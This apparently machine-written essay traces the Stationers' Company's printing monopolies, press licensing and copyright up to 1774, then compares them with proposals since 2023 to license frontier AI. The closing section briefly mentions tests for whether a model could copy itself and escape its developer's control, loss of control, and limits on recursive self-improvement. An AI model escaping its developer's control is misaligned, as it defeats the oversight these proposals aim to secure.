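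Deazley explains the grouping as a matter of security, saying that Parliament left the king in charge of the press for the same reason it left him in charge of munitions. But the exemption covered every grant that concerned printing, which was much broader than security required. Although prognostications could stray into politics, a monopoly on spelling books was not needed to keep the realm safe. The exemption therefore protected the shareholders' income from schoolbooks as well as the king's power over seditious books.

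The courts did not help outsiders either. In *Stationers v. Seymour* (1677), the judges upheld the almanac patent, reasoning that an almanac has no particular author and therefore belongs to the king.

### Thomas Carnan and the almanacs

Almanacs were the most valuable part of the English Stock. In the five years before 1775 the Company published just over half a million a year. When the bookseller Thomas Carnan began to publish his own, the Company sued him. The Lord Chancellor asked the Court of Common Pleas whether the Crown had the power to grant a monopoly on almanacs.

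Carnan's lawyers conceded that the Crown should control Bibles, prayer books and statutes, because the public needs an authentic text of its religion and its laws. They argued that an almanac, however, was worth having only if it was correct, and that competition would make it so. In May 1775 the judges ruled that the Crown had no power to give the Stationers the exclusive right to print almanacs. Within months the Company had hired Charles Hutton, a professor of mathematics, to check the astronomical data in its almanacs, which lends some support to Carnan's argument.

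The Company reportedly offered Carnan £10,000 to stop competing, and he refused. It also stopped paying the universities, since it no longer had a monopoly to share. In 1779 Lord North, who was both Prime Minister and Chancellor of Oxford, introduced a bill to restore the monopoly to the Company and the two universities. The Commons rejected it by 60 votes to 40.

A tax eventually succeeded in keeping most small publishers out of the almanac market. Almanacs had to be printed on stamped paper, so publishers paid the duty before they sold any copies. In 1781 Parliament, with the Company's encouragement, doubled the duty on single-sheet almanacs from 2d to 4d and used the money to compensate the universities. For a small publisher printing 10,000 sheets, the advance payment rose from about £83 to £167. The Company was already paying about £6,000 for stamps every summer. Most small publishers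 had too little capital to pay the higher duty, or would not risk it against a firm that had dominated the market for so long.

Carnan kept selling about 100,000 almanacs a year, while the Company's average fell to around 385,000. The combined total was slightly less than the Company had published alone before 1775, so he seems mostly to have taken its customers rather than found new ones. He died in 1788, the Company bought his business, and over the next ten years its sales climbed back above 520,000. Serious competition returned only when Parliament abolished the duty in 1834. Deazley thinks the abolition mattered much more than the 1775 judgment.

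### A monopoly without a censor

The almanac case also shows that the patents were separate from licensing. Parliament let press licensing lapse in 1695, but the Company kept its legal monopoly of almanacs for another eighty years. Even while licensing was in force, a printer could have gone to prison for making an exact copy of the Archbishop's own Catechism, a harmless text, because somebody else held the right to print it.

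Loewenstein (2002), in *The Author's Due*, argues that the book trade's monopolies grew up alongside censorship and cannot be understood apart from it. This is a fair account of the politics, since the patent holders of 1586 exploited the government's fear of sedition and the exemption of 1624 rested on that fear. But a shared political origin does not mean that the monopolies and censorship had the same effect on competitors. The English Stock made its money from exclusive rights to particular books, and an AI licence would confer no such rights. The stamp duty of 1781 is a better precedent for critics of AI licensing, because it gave the Company no exclusive rights and charged every publisher the same rate, yet still drove nearly all of the Company's competitors out of the market.

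## Whether the Company served the state or the state served the Company

The caps and the patents made some Stationers rich, but that does not prove the Stationers asked for them. Some historians think the Crown created the monopoly because it wanted censorship. Others think the book trade wanted protection from competitors and offered censorship in return. Critics of AI licensing rely on something like the second account, because they suspect that the firms asking for licences want protection from competitors.

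### The dispute over the charter

The argument that the Crown initiated the Company's charter of 1557 rests on the charter's preamble. In it Queen Mary, who was restoring Catholicism, declared that heretics were publishing seditious books every day and that she wished to provide "a suitable remedy". A. W. Pollard wrote in 1916 that there was no need to look behind this statement, and Harry Ransom took much the same view in 1956. L. R. Patterson, a historian of copyright, agreed in 1968 that Mary wanted an effective agency for censorship, though he left open who had first suggested the charter. *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England* (Robertson, 2009) describes an exchange in which the Stationers received their monopoly for helping to check seditious books.

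Deazley sets out the older opinions but is sceptical of them. The guild had asked Henry VIII for a charter in 1542 without success, fifteen years before Mary granted one. Most of what she granted was normal for a London company, including the right to own property, govern its members and search for bad workmanship. The charter also did not do much for censorship. A year later Mary was still complaining of heretical books secretly printed in England, and she put anyone who owned one under martial law.

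Elizabeth I, a Protestant, then confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Cyndia Clegg, a historian of Elizabethan censorship, finds it hard to believe that a body founded to suppress Protestant books could have passed so easily to a Protestant queen. The easy transfer is weaker evidence against that purpose than it looks, because searchers who could find Protestant books could also find Catholic ones, and Elizabeth may have been happy to keep the organisation and change its targets.

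Clegg's figures on the censors are more persuasive. A church censor's approval was rare in the Register in the 1560s and appeared in only 7 per cent of entries in the 1570s. When Elizabeth's government wanted to suppress a book, it mostly relied on royal proclamations and treason laws. A 1581 statute made writing or printing seditious matter against the Queen a capital offence. If the Crown had created the Company mainly to censor the press, it used the Company surprisingly little for the first twenty years.

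John Feather, a historian of publishing, calls the Stationers' charter "a perfectly regular transaction" that the guild probably initiated. David Loades, a historian of the Tudors, also thinks it came out of the Crown's ordinary dealings with a trade. But the Stationers, unlike ordinary guilds, got the sole right to practise their craft, which excluded members of every other London company. The Stationers probably asked for a charter for their own reasons, and Mary I made it unusually generous because she feared heresy.

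### Lobbying for the decrees

The Company's later lobbying is better documented. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1566* (Deazley 2008) identifies the decree as the first measure to link the Company's property explicitly to control of opinion. In 1586 the patent holders made the same link themselves, telling the Privy Council that their privileges kept heresy and treason out of print. The Stationers were now offering to guard the press for the Queen, whereas in 1559 she had merely ordered them to obey her Injunctions.

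Clegg calls the decree that followed "a genuine triumph" for the Company and the privileged printers. It put the Star Chamber's authority behind the Company's private ordinances, including its rules on who owned which title. A government that cared only about heresy would have had little reason to punish one Stationer for reprinting another's harmless book. Harvey goes further and argues that most of the state's direct attempts to regulate printing were about trade more than content, and that the Star Chamber acted at the Company's behest in both 1586 and 1637.

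The evidence favours Deazley, who disputes Feather's view that unrest over the patents was the only reason for the decree of 1586. Seven of Elizabeth's eleven proclamations against dangerous books came between 1570 and 1583. In 1577 the lawyer William Lambarde received a commission to draft a law on the content of books, and he proposed a licensing board of twelve, only three of them clergymen. John Whitgift, the Archbishop of Canterbury, wanted to leave licensing to himself and the Bishop of London, and Elizabeth chose his plan. Lawyers and bishops were arguing over who should censor, and they would have done so even if nobody had held a patent.

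The state also benefited from the decree. Only 13 per cent of entries had official approval in 1585, but Clegg's figure for the 1580s as a whole is 42 per cent, so the share must have been far higher in some other years, most likely those after 1586.

The trade did not get everything it asked for, either. In 1604 the Stationers' Company's *The humble petition of the stationers, printers and booke-sellers* sought support for a bill to limit the number of master printers, but Parliament passed no such law until 1662. The established printers had wanted a firm cap for at least a generation when the Star Chamber named twenty master printers in 1637, and by then Charles I had his own reasons for wanting fewer presses. Robertson considers licensing in the 1630s the strictest of the century. He reports 70 acts of censorship after publication between 1625 and 1640, compared with 25 in the 22 years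 of James I's reign and 23 in the 45 years of Elizabeth's.

### The *Humble Remonstrance*

The Company lost the support of the Star Chamber in 1641. According to Fredrick Siebert, a historian of press freedom, the old monopolists and master printers were desperate by 1643. Journeymen were opening their own shops, piracy was rampant and few people bothered to enter their titles in the Register.

In April the Company appealed to Parliament in a pamphlet by Henry Parker, *To the High Court of Parliament*, better known by its subtitle, the *Humble Remonstrance*. A handwritten note on a surviving copy names Parker, a prominent writer on Parliament's side, as the author. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley, 2008) quotes its main arguments at length.

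Parker first argued that Parliament needed strict examiners to suppress harmful books, and that nobody could prosecute offenders as effectively as the Stationers. He then argued that competition among too many printers and apprentices would make the trade poor, and that poor printers would break the law, just as cattle break out of an overstocked field when the grass fails. By this reasoning, limiting the number of printers would prevent sedition as well as protect the existing ones. In return for the Stationers' service, Parker wanted Parliament to secure the members' "propriety in copies", meaning their sole rights to their titles.

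The argument about poverty had some merit, since the judges of 1637 had also blamed secret printing on men without regular work. But Parker did not mention that the Stationers' own privileges, the patents and the caps, had made lawful work scarcer and so worsened the problem that the Stationers were asking Parliament to protect them from.

Parker knew that his readers disliked monopolies, so he tried to show that property in books was different. Books were not necessities like food and clothing, he argued, and many were useful to only a few people. If anyone could reprint any title, fewer publishers would take on worthwhile books, and authors who lived on the value of their copies would stop writing. Widows and orphans also depended on copies, and Parker saw no reason why a "production of the Brain" should have less protection than other goods. His point about new books is good, and people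 still defend copyright on similar grounds. It hardly applies to the ABC, the psalms or the almanac, which were close to necessities and had no living author to encourage. Parker also claimed that exclusive rights made books cheaper, but Sparke's tract had given Parliament examples of the opposite two years earlier.

Parliament's ordinance of June 1643 praised the Company's diligence and again protected its members' titles. Deazley thinks the Company's offer to help suppress harmful books probably persuaded Parliament, whose own orders against such books had failed. Parker had also complained about the number of printing houses and apprentices. Parliament gave the Stationers enough to secure their help, but it did not bring back the cap on printers, which would have been worth a great deal to them.

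### L'Estrange, Atkyns and what they wanted

Twenty years later, the loudest complaints came from royalists who thought the arrangement served the king poorly. The Licensing Act of 1662 had restored the Company's power to search. Roger L'Estrange, in *Considerations and proposals in order to the regulation of the press* (1663), argued that the Stationers used this power to pursue pirates while neglecting sedition, and that they should not police themselves. Nipps describes a search that fits his complaint. Soon after the Act, searchers removed an almanac called *Poore Robin* from Marmaduke Johnson's premises because it infringed the Company's monopoly.

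L'Estrange wanted the job himself. He had supported the king in the Civil War and, according to Hetet's *Roger L'Estrange and No Blinde Guides, 1660*, was bitterly disappointed when Charles II gave posts to men who had once been on the other side. In August 1663 the king put him in charge of licensing, with the power to search for and confiscate illegal books. The king also gave him the sole right to print newsbooks, advertisements and short reports of events. L'Estrange had accused the Stationers of letting private profit interfere with a public duty, but he now held a monopoly of news himself, along with the power to confiscate news printed by others. He did do the work, since Nipps finds dozens of arrest warrants issued to him.

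Richard Atkyns made the fuller case against the Company in *The Original and Growth of Printing* (1664), just before the Act was due for renewal. The Stationers, he wrote, were "both Parties and Judges", and nobody could expect them to punish themselves. London had at least 600 booksellers, and two or three thousand people belonged to the Company, but by his estimate licensed books could employ no more than a third of them. Illegal books also paid much better. Atkyns had seen *Killing no Murder*, an eight-leaf pamphlet that justified assassinating Oliver Cromwell, on sale for 5 shillings, ten to fifteen times the 4d or 6d charged for a licensed pamphlet of that size. He claimed that the richest Stationers got poor journeymen or apprentices to print such things and shared the profits with them.

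He also cited an unnamed gentleman, apparently L'Estrange, who said that the Company had prosecuted one person and fined nobody since the Act. The claim is damning if true, but it apparently comes from the Company's chief rival for the work.

Atkyns wanted the king to govern printing through the holders of royal patents. He compared printing to Crown land at Windsor, where the neighbours stole deer and timber from the open common. If the king enclosed the land into parks and gave each one to a keeper, the keepers would guard them because they shared the profits. Likewise, a patent holder would defend the king's rights along with his own.

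Atkyns stood to gain from this idea. He and his wife claimed the patent for law books, and by his own account he had spent more than £1,000 and over 23 years defending it in court. After the Restoration the Company had printed *Poulton's Abridgement*, a law book named in the patent, relying only on an entry in its own Register. Atkyns says the Company sold the edition for £1,600. He asked Parliament to declare that such entries had no force against a patent, to let the law patentee search for unlicensed law books, and to give patent holders half the penalty for illegal printing of their books.

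Even Atkyns's history of printing supported his lawsuit. In his account, Henry VI spent 1,500 marks to smuggle a Dutch printer to Oxford, which would have made printing the king's private property. Other historians credited William Caxton, a merchant, with bringing printing to England, and Atkyns admitted that if they were right he would lose one of his best arguments.

None of this disproves what Atkyns said about the Stationers' incentives, and some of the Company's own printers agreed with him that the booksellers who dominated it abused their power. But his remedy had the same fault, since a patentee for law books had good reason to hunt for pirated law books but not for pamphlets against the king. Atkyns raised this objection himself, and his only answer was that protecting the patented books would "go a great way" towards preventing libels, and that Parliament could do the rest with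 heavier penalties and fewer presses.

### Capture or bargain

The Company influenced the rules a good deal but never controlled them. If it had, one would expect it to have got what it asked for even when the government gained nothing. The protection of its private ordinances in 1586 looks like such a case. But Henry VIII turned the Stationers down in 1542, and Parliament passed no cap on the number of master printers after the petition of 1604 and left it out again in 1643. Even when the Star Chamber did fix the number, it let churchmen fill the vacancies.

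Capture of enforcement is more plausible, at least in the 1660s. A historian could test it by comparing the Company's searches for pirated books with its searches for seditious ones, and both with the number of offences. The existing counts cover only books the authorities objected to. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie found about 400 suspect books in official and Company records for 1641 to 1700, or 0.4 per cent of the trade's output. Robertson, who disputes McKenzie's work, used more sources and found at least 2,500, or about 2.75 per cent. Neither count shows how many of these books the Stationers caught, or how many pirated almanacs they seized in the same years.

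The Company also does not fit the idea of a captured regulator well, because it had never been independent of the trade. The Crown had given a guild power over its own members, so it had to expect some favouritism. When royalists complained, Charles II was able to appoint L'Estrange, a hostile outsider, which would have been much harder if the government's enforcement had been thoroughly captured.

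The record fits a bargain better than it fits either side simply serving the other. Each had something the other wanted, and each held back when the terms were poor. The *Humble Remonstrance* sets out the Stationers' side of the bargain, and the ordinance shows which parts Parliament accepted. Atkyns's complaint also fits, since he was telling the king that the Stationers had taken their privileges without doing the enforcement expected in return. Parliament still renewed the Act and left them their powers, perhaps because poor enforcement by people who knew the trade was better than none.

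A bargain between a government and an industry can be as bad for outsiders as regulatory capture. When the Crown and the Stationers came to terms, neither had to consult the journeymen who could not open a shop or the parents who bought the Company's ABC books. A government that badly wanted something only the leading AI developers could supply might likewise protect them from competitors without being deceived or corrupted.

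## How the licensing system ended and what became of the monopoly

The lapse of press licensing in 1695 is the closest thing to a test of how much licensing had protected the Stationers. If print licences and the cap on master printers had kept competitors out, new firms should have appeared once both were gone. By then, critics of the licensing laws had complained about the trade's monopolies for half a century, and the House of Commons took up many of their complaints.

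### Milton and Locke on the monopoly

In *Areopagitica*, his famous defence of free inquiry, Milton also accused the book trade of lobbying. Rose, in *The Public Sphere and the Emergence of Copyright*, quotes his claim that Parliament had brought back licensing in 1643 through the "fraud of some old patentees and monopolisers in the trade of bookselling". Milton wrote that they had talked about the Company's poor and each man's right to his own copy, but really wanted power over their neighbours.

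The *Humble Remonstrance* proves that the Company lobbied, but evidence of fraud is harder to find, because Parker made the Company's requests openly. Rose thinks the Company's leaders sincerely saw themselves as champions of order.

Milton described the censors as monopolists too, asking in *Areopagitica* whether Parliament would set "an oligarchy of twenty engrossers" over the city's new learning and bring a famine upon people's minds. An engrosser was a dealer who bought up grain to force up the price. The number matches the 1637 cap of twenty master printers, but Milton most likely meant the censors, because the ordinance he was attacking had not restored that cap. The passage is more an analogy than an economic argument, since he says little about what books cost or who could open a shop.

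In January 1693, when the Licensing Act was up for renewal, the philosopher John Locke wrote to his friend Edward Clarke, the MP for Taunton, and asked him to consider the interests of book buyers as well as booksellers. Willinsky (2017), in *When the Law Advances Access to Learning*, quotes Locke's complaint that the Stationers' Company had a patent for most of the ancient Latin authors and was using it to keep out better editions from abroad. Parliament still renewed the Act in March, but only for two years, and eleven peers protested that it set up "many Monopolies".

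Locke followed up in 1694 with a memorandum on the Act. The patents gave the Company the sole right to print authors such as Cicero in England, and the Act stopped anyone else from importing them. With no competition at home or abroad, the Company could sell badly printed texts at "excessive rates". Locke's example was a new edition of Cicero, with corrections by the scholar Gronovius, which the Company kept in its custody for "a good while". The booksellers then demanded 6s. 8d. a copy.

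Locke asked whether the restraint on the classics did anything to prevent seditious pamphlets, the supposed purpose of the Act. A censor could have read every new pamphlet in London without the Company owning the rights to Cicero. Locke also opposed the censorship, and compared it to gagging a man for fear that he might talk heresy. But Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*, finds that Locke directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers".

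Locke wanted to limit exclusive rights rather than abolish them. He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of authors who had lived before printing, but he would have let a bookseller who bought a living author's work keep the rights to it for perhaps 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. Milton had accepted the Stationers' rights in their titles without asking how long they should last.

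Locke's evidence was mostly his own experience as a buyer, and the English market for scholarly Latin may have been too small to pay for good editions, whoever printed them. But if that was the whole problem, the Company had little reason to keep the foreign editions out.

### The Commons' eighteen reasons

In April 1695 Clarke reported to the House of Commons from a committee that had drafted eighteen reasons for refusing to renew the Act, the last of them unnumbered.

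| Objection | Reasons | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, the Register and the penalties that protected them | 2, 3, 8, 13 | 4 |
| Obstacles to importing books | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Restrictions on printers, type founders, booksellers and smiths, and Streater's exemption | 10, 11, 12, 14, last | 5 |
| No limit on the censor's fees | 9 | 1 |
| Undefined offences, house searches and excessive punishments | 15, 16, 17 | 3 |
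| Failure to deal with seditious books | 1 | 1 |

On this count, fourteen of the eighteen reasons concern trade and three concern liberty. A few could fit another category. The third, for example, also includes the complaint that Parliament could not order anything printed until the Company had entered it in the Register. But no reasonable sorting would assign more reasons to liberty than to trade.

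Several of the trade reasons describe barriers to entry. The tenth objected that the limits on numbers kept trained printers and type founders from working at their trade, even if they belonged to the Company. The eleventh objected to making master printers hire journeymen for whom they had no work. The sixth objected to delay, because the Act set no deadline for the Company and the bishops to send someone to inspect imported books. Even if nobody refused the importer anything, a shipment of wet books could rot at the custom house while he went bankrupt. Delay would hurt an importer with most of his money in one cargo much more than a rich one.

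Of the three reasons about liberty, two are objections to the searches and the punishments. The third is that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them, so under James II, a Catholic, the term could have covered books against Catholicism. Even these reasons do not include the claim that censorship before publication is wrong. Kazan quotes the Victorian historian Macaulay's verdict that "not a word is said" on the principle of unlicensed printing.

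The list is good evidence of which arguments the Commons thought would work, but weaker evidence of why members voted as they did. The committee was writing for the House of Lords, where the bishops sat, and an attack on censorship itself might have failed at once. The list was also partly Locke's. Deazley calls the parallels with Locke's memorandum "striking", and Clarke was Locke's friend. But Locke was not the Act's only critic, since some independent printers and booksellers had petitioned against it in 1693, saying it kept them from doing business.

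### A replacement that never came

The Commons did not set out to end licensing. In January 1695 one of its committees recommended continuing the Act along with other expiring laws. The House rejected this advice on 11 February, but on the same day appointed Clarke and others to prepare a new bill for regulating the press.

Clarke's bill would have kept the censors for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state, but not for books on science and the arts. Anyone setting up a press would have had to give notice, and every book would have had to carry the printer's name, so that the authorities could find whoever was responsible. According to Willinsky, the bill would have preserved neither the Company's monopolies nor the universities' printing rights.

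Four days after the House ordered the bill, the Master of the Company called an emergency meeting, where the Company agreed to petition against it. The Stationers told the Commons that without protection for their property in books, they and many widows would be "utterly ruined". The journeymen also petitioned, complaining that the bill would leave the trade open to all, although the caps had hurt journeymen more than anyone. They evidently wanted to enter the protected trade more than they wanted to end its protection.

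In March, Clarke and the lawyer John Freke described the opposition in a letter to Locke, which Deazley quotes. The court, the bishops and the Company all said that the bill failed to secure property, but they meant different things. The court wanted to keep granting patents, and the Company wanted its Register to decide who owned what. Clarke and Freke thought the bishops joined in because "property" was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". Locke suggested giving authors a right for a fixed number of years. Clarke and Freke thought this unnecessary because an owner could already sue for damages at common law.

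The bill was still in committee when the session ended. Meanwhile, the Lords had put the old Act back on the list of laws to be continued. The Commons gave its eighteen reasons for objecting on 17 April, and the Lords gave way the next day. Licensing ceased on 3 May 1695. Some members may have expected only a temporary gap, like the one between 1679 and 1685.

Deazley thinks the bill failed mainly because it gave no protection to property in books. The Company could have had a new licensing law without exclusive rights, but it fought the bill. This is some of the best evidence that the leading Stationers valued their titles and patents more than the censor's licence. Deazley counts twelve attempts to regulate the press by statute in the following decade, starting with Clarke's bill. Only one passed, a measure against blasphemy. For other offences, the government relied on prosecuting people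 for seditious libel after they had published.

### Who entered the trade

The lapse removed the censor's licence, the cap on master printers, compulsory entry in the Register and the ban on presses in most of the country. It did not cancel the royal patents, which rested on the Crown's own powers.

New firms appeared fastest in newspaper publishing. When licensing ended, London had one newspaper, the government's *Gazette*. Rose reports that five more had started by the end of May 1695, and at least nine more within a decade, including Daniel Defoe's *Review* and the *Daily Courant*. By 1704 readers were buying about 44,000 newspapers a week, and by 1711 probably 70,000.

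War with France, party politics and the frequent elections required by an Act of 1694 all increased the demand for news, and they explain much of the growth in sales. None of these causes began in May 1695, so they cannot easily explain five new papers in four weeks. Licensing had almost certainly been holding those papers back. But newspaper publishers wrote or copied fresh news for every issue and did not need old titles, so this was the part of the trade where copyrights gave the established booksellers the least protection.

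The figures for printing houses are less clear. In 1724 the printer Samuel Negus listed 75 in London for the government. The legal limit had been twenty, but London already had more than that before licensing ended in 1695, because the cap had worked slowly and had lapsed for six years. The two figures therefore don't show how much the trade grew after 1695. Negus's list may also be incomplete, because he was sorting printers by their loyalty to George I and any who worked in secret had good reason to stay off it.

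Provincial printing is a cleaner comparison, because the Act had banned it almost everywhere. William Bonny left London and set up a press in Bristol in 1695, Norwich had a printer by 1701, and Negus listed 28 printing houses outside London in 1724. Most of these printers made their living from local newspapers, notices and forms. They often sold books too, but the books and the right to print them usually came from London.

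### What the booksellers kept

The Company still had the English Stock, and with it the almanac monopoly that Carnan broke in 1775. The leading London booksellers also protected their other titles without a licensing law, by forming syndicates known as congers. At first the members agreed to take a certain number of copies of a new book at a wholesale price, which spread the risk. Later they bought copyrights together and divided them into shares, sometimes very small ones, which they traded at auctions open only to invited booksellers. A newcomer with a press and plenty of money could still be unable to buy a share in a book that sold steadily every year.

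Sharing the risk helped a group of booksellers pay for Samuel Johnson's *Dictionary* of 1755, which took years to prepare. But it also gave all the large firms a stake in the same titles, and so a common interest in refusing to supply shops that stocked pirated copies.

These shares were worth little if anyone could legally reprint the books. After Parliament had repeatedly refused to restore licensing, the booksellers changed their argument and asked for a law to protect authors and encourage learning. Parliament responded with the Statute of Anne in 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights from him, fourteen years of copyright, and another fourteen if the author was still alive when the first term ended. Books already in print got twenty-one years. Copyright owners did not have to belong to the Company. An owner had to enter the title in the Register before he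 could claim the penalties for piracy, but if the Company's clerk refused to enter it, he could advertise in the *Gazette* instead. The statute also allowed imports of books in Latin and Greek, as Locke had wanted.

Historians disagree about who gained from the Statute. Willinsky quotes Feather's view that it ensured "the continued dominance of English publishing by a few London firms", whereas Deazley emphasises its public purpose, although he agrees that Parliament gave in to the trade's lobbying. Both views can be right, because the time limits were a real change in the law, but authors usually had to sell their copyright to a bookseller to get into print, and the most valuable old titles already had owners. The Tonson firm, for example, held rights in Shakespeare and in Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

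The leading booksellers therefore did not need the censor's licence or the cap to remain dominant after 1695. But the licensing laws had also enforced the Register, so the large firms had built up their stock of titles with the state's help and kept it in a freer market. Critics of AI licensing could fairly argue that advantages gained under a licensing law may outlast it. We don't know how much of the booksellers' later dominance came from the titles they already held. Measuring this would require their market share before and after 1695, and "a few London firms" is only a rough judgement of it.

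The Statute's protection for old books ran out in 1731. The London booksellers then claimed that copyright had always existed at common law and lasted for ever, and that the Statute had added only temporary penalties. In *Tonson v. Collins* (1762) their lawyer, William Blackstone, supported this claim with Locke's theory that people own what they produce by their labour, and argued that mental work deserved the same reward as physical work. Deazley doubts that Locke believed in copyright at common law, and Locke had certainly wanted a time limit.

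The Court of King's Bench accepted the booksellers' claim in *Millar v. Taylor* in 1769. Five years later, in *Donaldson v. Becket*, the House of Lords rejected it. Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller who sold cheap reprints, had published James Thomson's poem *The Seasons* after its term under the Statute had expired, and the Lords lifted the injunction against him. The London trade went back to Parliament for help that year with a bill, but it never became law. *The Booksellers' Bill 1774* (Johnson, 2022) examines that bill.

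## What AI licensing proposals since 2023 would require

The main proposals for licensing frontier AI would require developers to show that their most capable models are safe. They differ on which developers this would cover, who should judge the evidence, and whether a company needs permission to train a model or only to release it. None would cap the number of licensees or let existing firms turn newcomers away. Nor would any give a developer something like the exclusive rights to books that sold every year, which helped keep the leading London booksellers dominant after 1695.

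### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to "take that license away". He also wanted independent audits and safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. In his written testimony, Altman more cautiously asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, which leaves open whether a developer would need anyone's approval. He did not say where the threshold should be, but he said new rules should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research.

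Six days later he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than today's. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how the developer released the resulting system. Projects below the threshold would not face "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

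Microsoft's policy blueprint *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licences for highly capable models and for the large data centres that run them. A developer would have to give advance notice of a large training run, assess the model's risks, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release.

The clearest case for acting before release is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by academics, policy researchers and AI company staff. It argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread quickly. If this is right, a fine after release may come too late. But the paper presents licensing as only one option. A government could instead rely partly on voluntary certification, or empower an authority to punish developers who broke safety standards.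 Licences would cover deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has found any yet. It suggests using a very large amount of training computation as a first sign of such a model, but acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a law. The definition excludes specialised models, including one built to design toxic chemicals, which the paper says other rules should cover.

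### The senators and the White House

The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 would have required licences for general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and for models with risky uses such as facial recognition. A small company selling facial recognition could therefore have needed a licence for a model that cost little to train. An independent oversight body would have issued licences only to developers that ran programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reports. The senators also anticipated regulatory capture, and wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

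Their bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is narrower. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over any information the department asked for, which could include the model's code and weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer whose model did badly in testing could still release it, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The department would have to draft a plan for such rules.

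In 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that new AI models could need approval before release, as medicines need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell them. This would be a licence in the full sense, but Hassett was making a remark, not presenting a draft law, and he did not specify the threshold, the agency or the tests. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described the executive order Trump signed in June as an incremental move towards a greater role for government.

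### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Until 2026 the company mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. In the June essay Amodei argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The rules would require tests for every frontier model and include a power to block or reverse its release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

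Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation.

The first requirement is that developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they release it. According to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026), they would also have to do this whenever they start training such a model or start using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

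The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or by private organisations that the government licenses. The testers would look for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. They would also stage cyberattacks on the developer to see whether a thief could steal the model's weights. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release, subject to a "well-defined administrative process".

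Under the third principle, independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei bases this on bank supervision, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that still summarises the plan in detail. The evaluators could be government officials or staff of licensed private organisations.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei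 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The fifth principle would tie progress to safety by having an agency set capability levels and the safeguards each level requires. The agency would block the training or use of models that reached a level without those safeguards. Hot Air reports that Amodei names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, and that he prefers this method to a limit on computing power.

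Amodei does not call the result a licence, and whether it would be one depends on whether a developer may release a model before the government has decided. A licence would make the developer wait, as English publishers had to wait for a censor with no deadline, while a power to block might let the developer go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that did set the agency a deadline. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model anyway if the evaluation ran late. Understaffing at the agency would therefore delay hardly anyone, whereas under a licence it would delay every developer.

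OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, comes closer to licensing. In the passage Deutscher quotes, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that going beyond successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Other critics doubt that anyone could judge such proof. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that scientists do not know how to reliably predict a model's dangers. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they say that case-by-case regulation might give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any safety licence. It was less serious for the English censor, who only had to decide whether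 he objected to a text.

### Who would be covered

Amodei's November principles are for companies at or near the frontier. The best guide to specific thresholds is the framework Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants the government to review these figures at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability.

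Hot Air objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low, because today's frontier models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many. The objection has some force against a law that used only the computing threshold. Under the June framework, a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt however large its model was. But it would lose the exemption as it grew, and a start-up that wanted to train at the scale of the leaders could reach $1 billion in annual spending before it had many customers.

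The table compares the proposals. "Not stated" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

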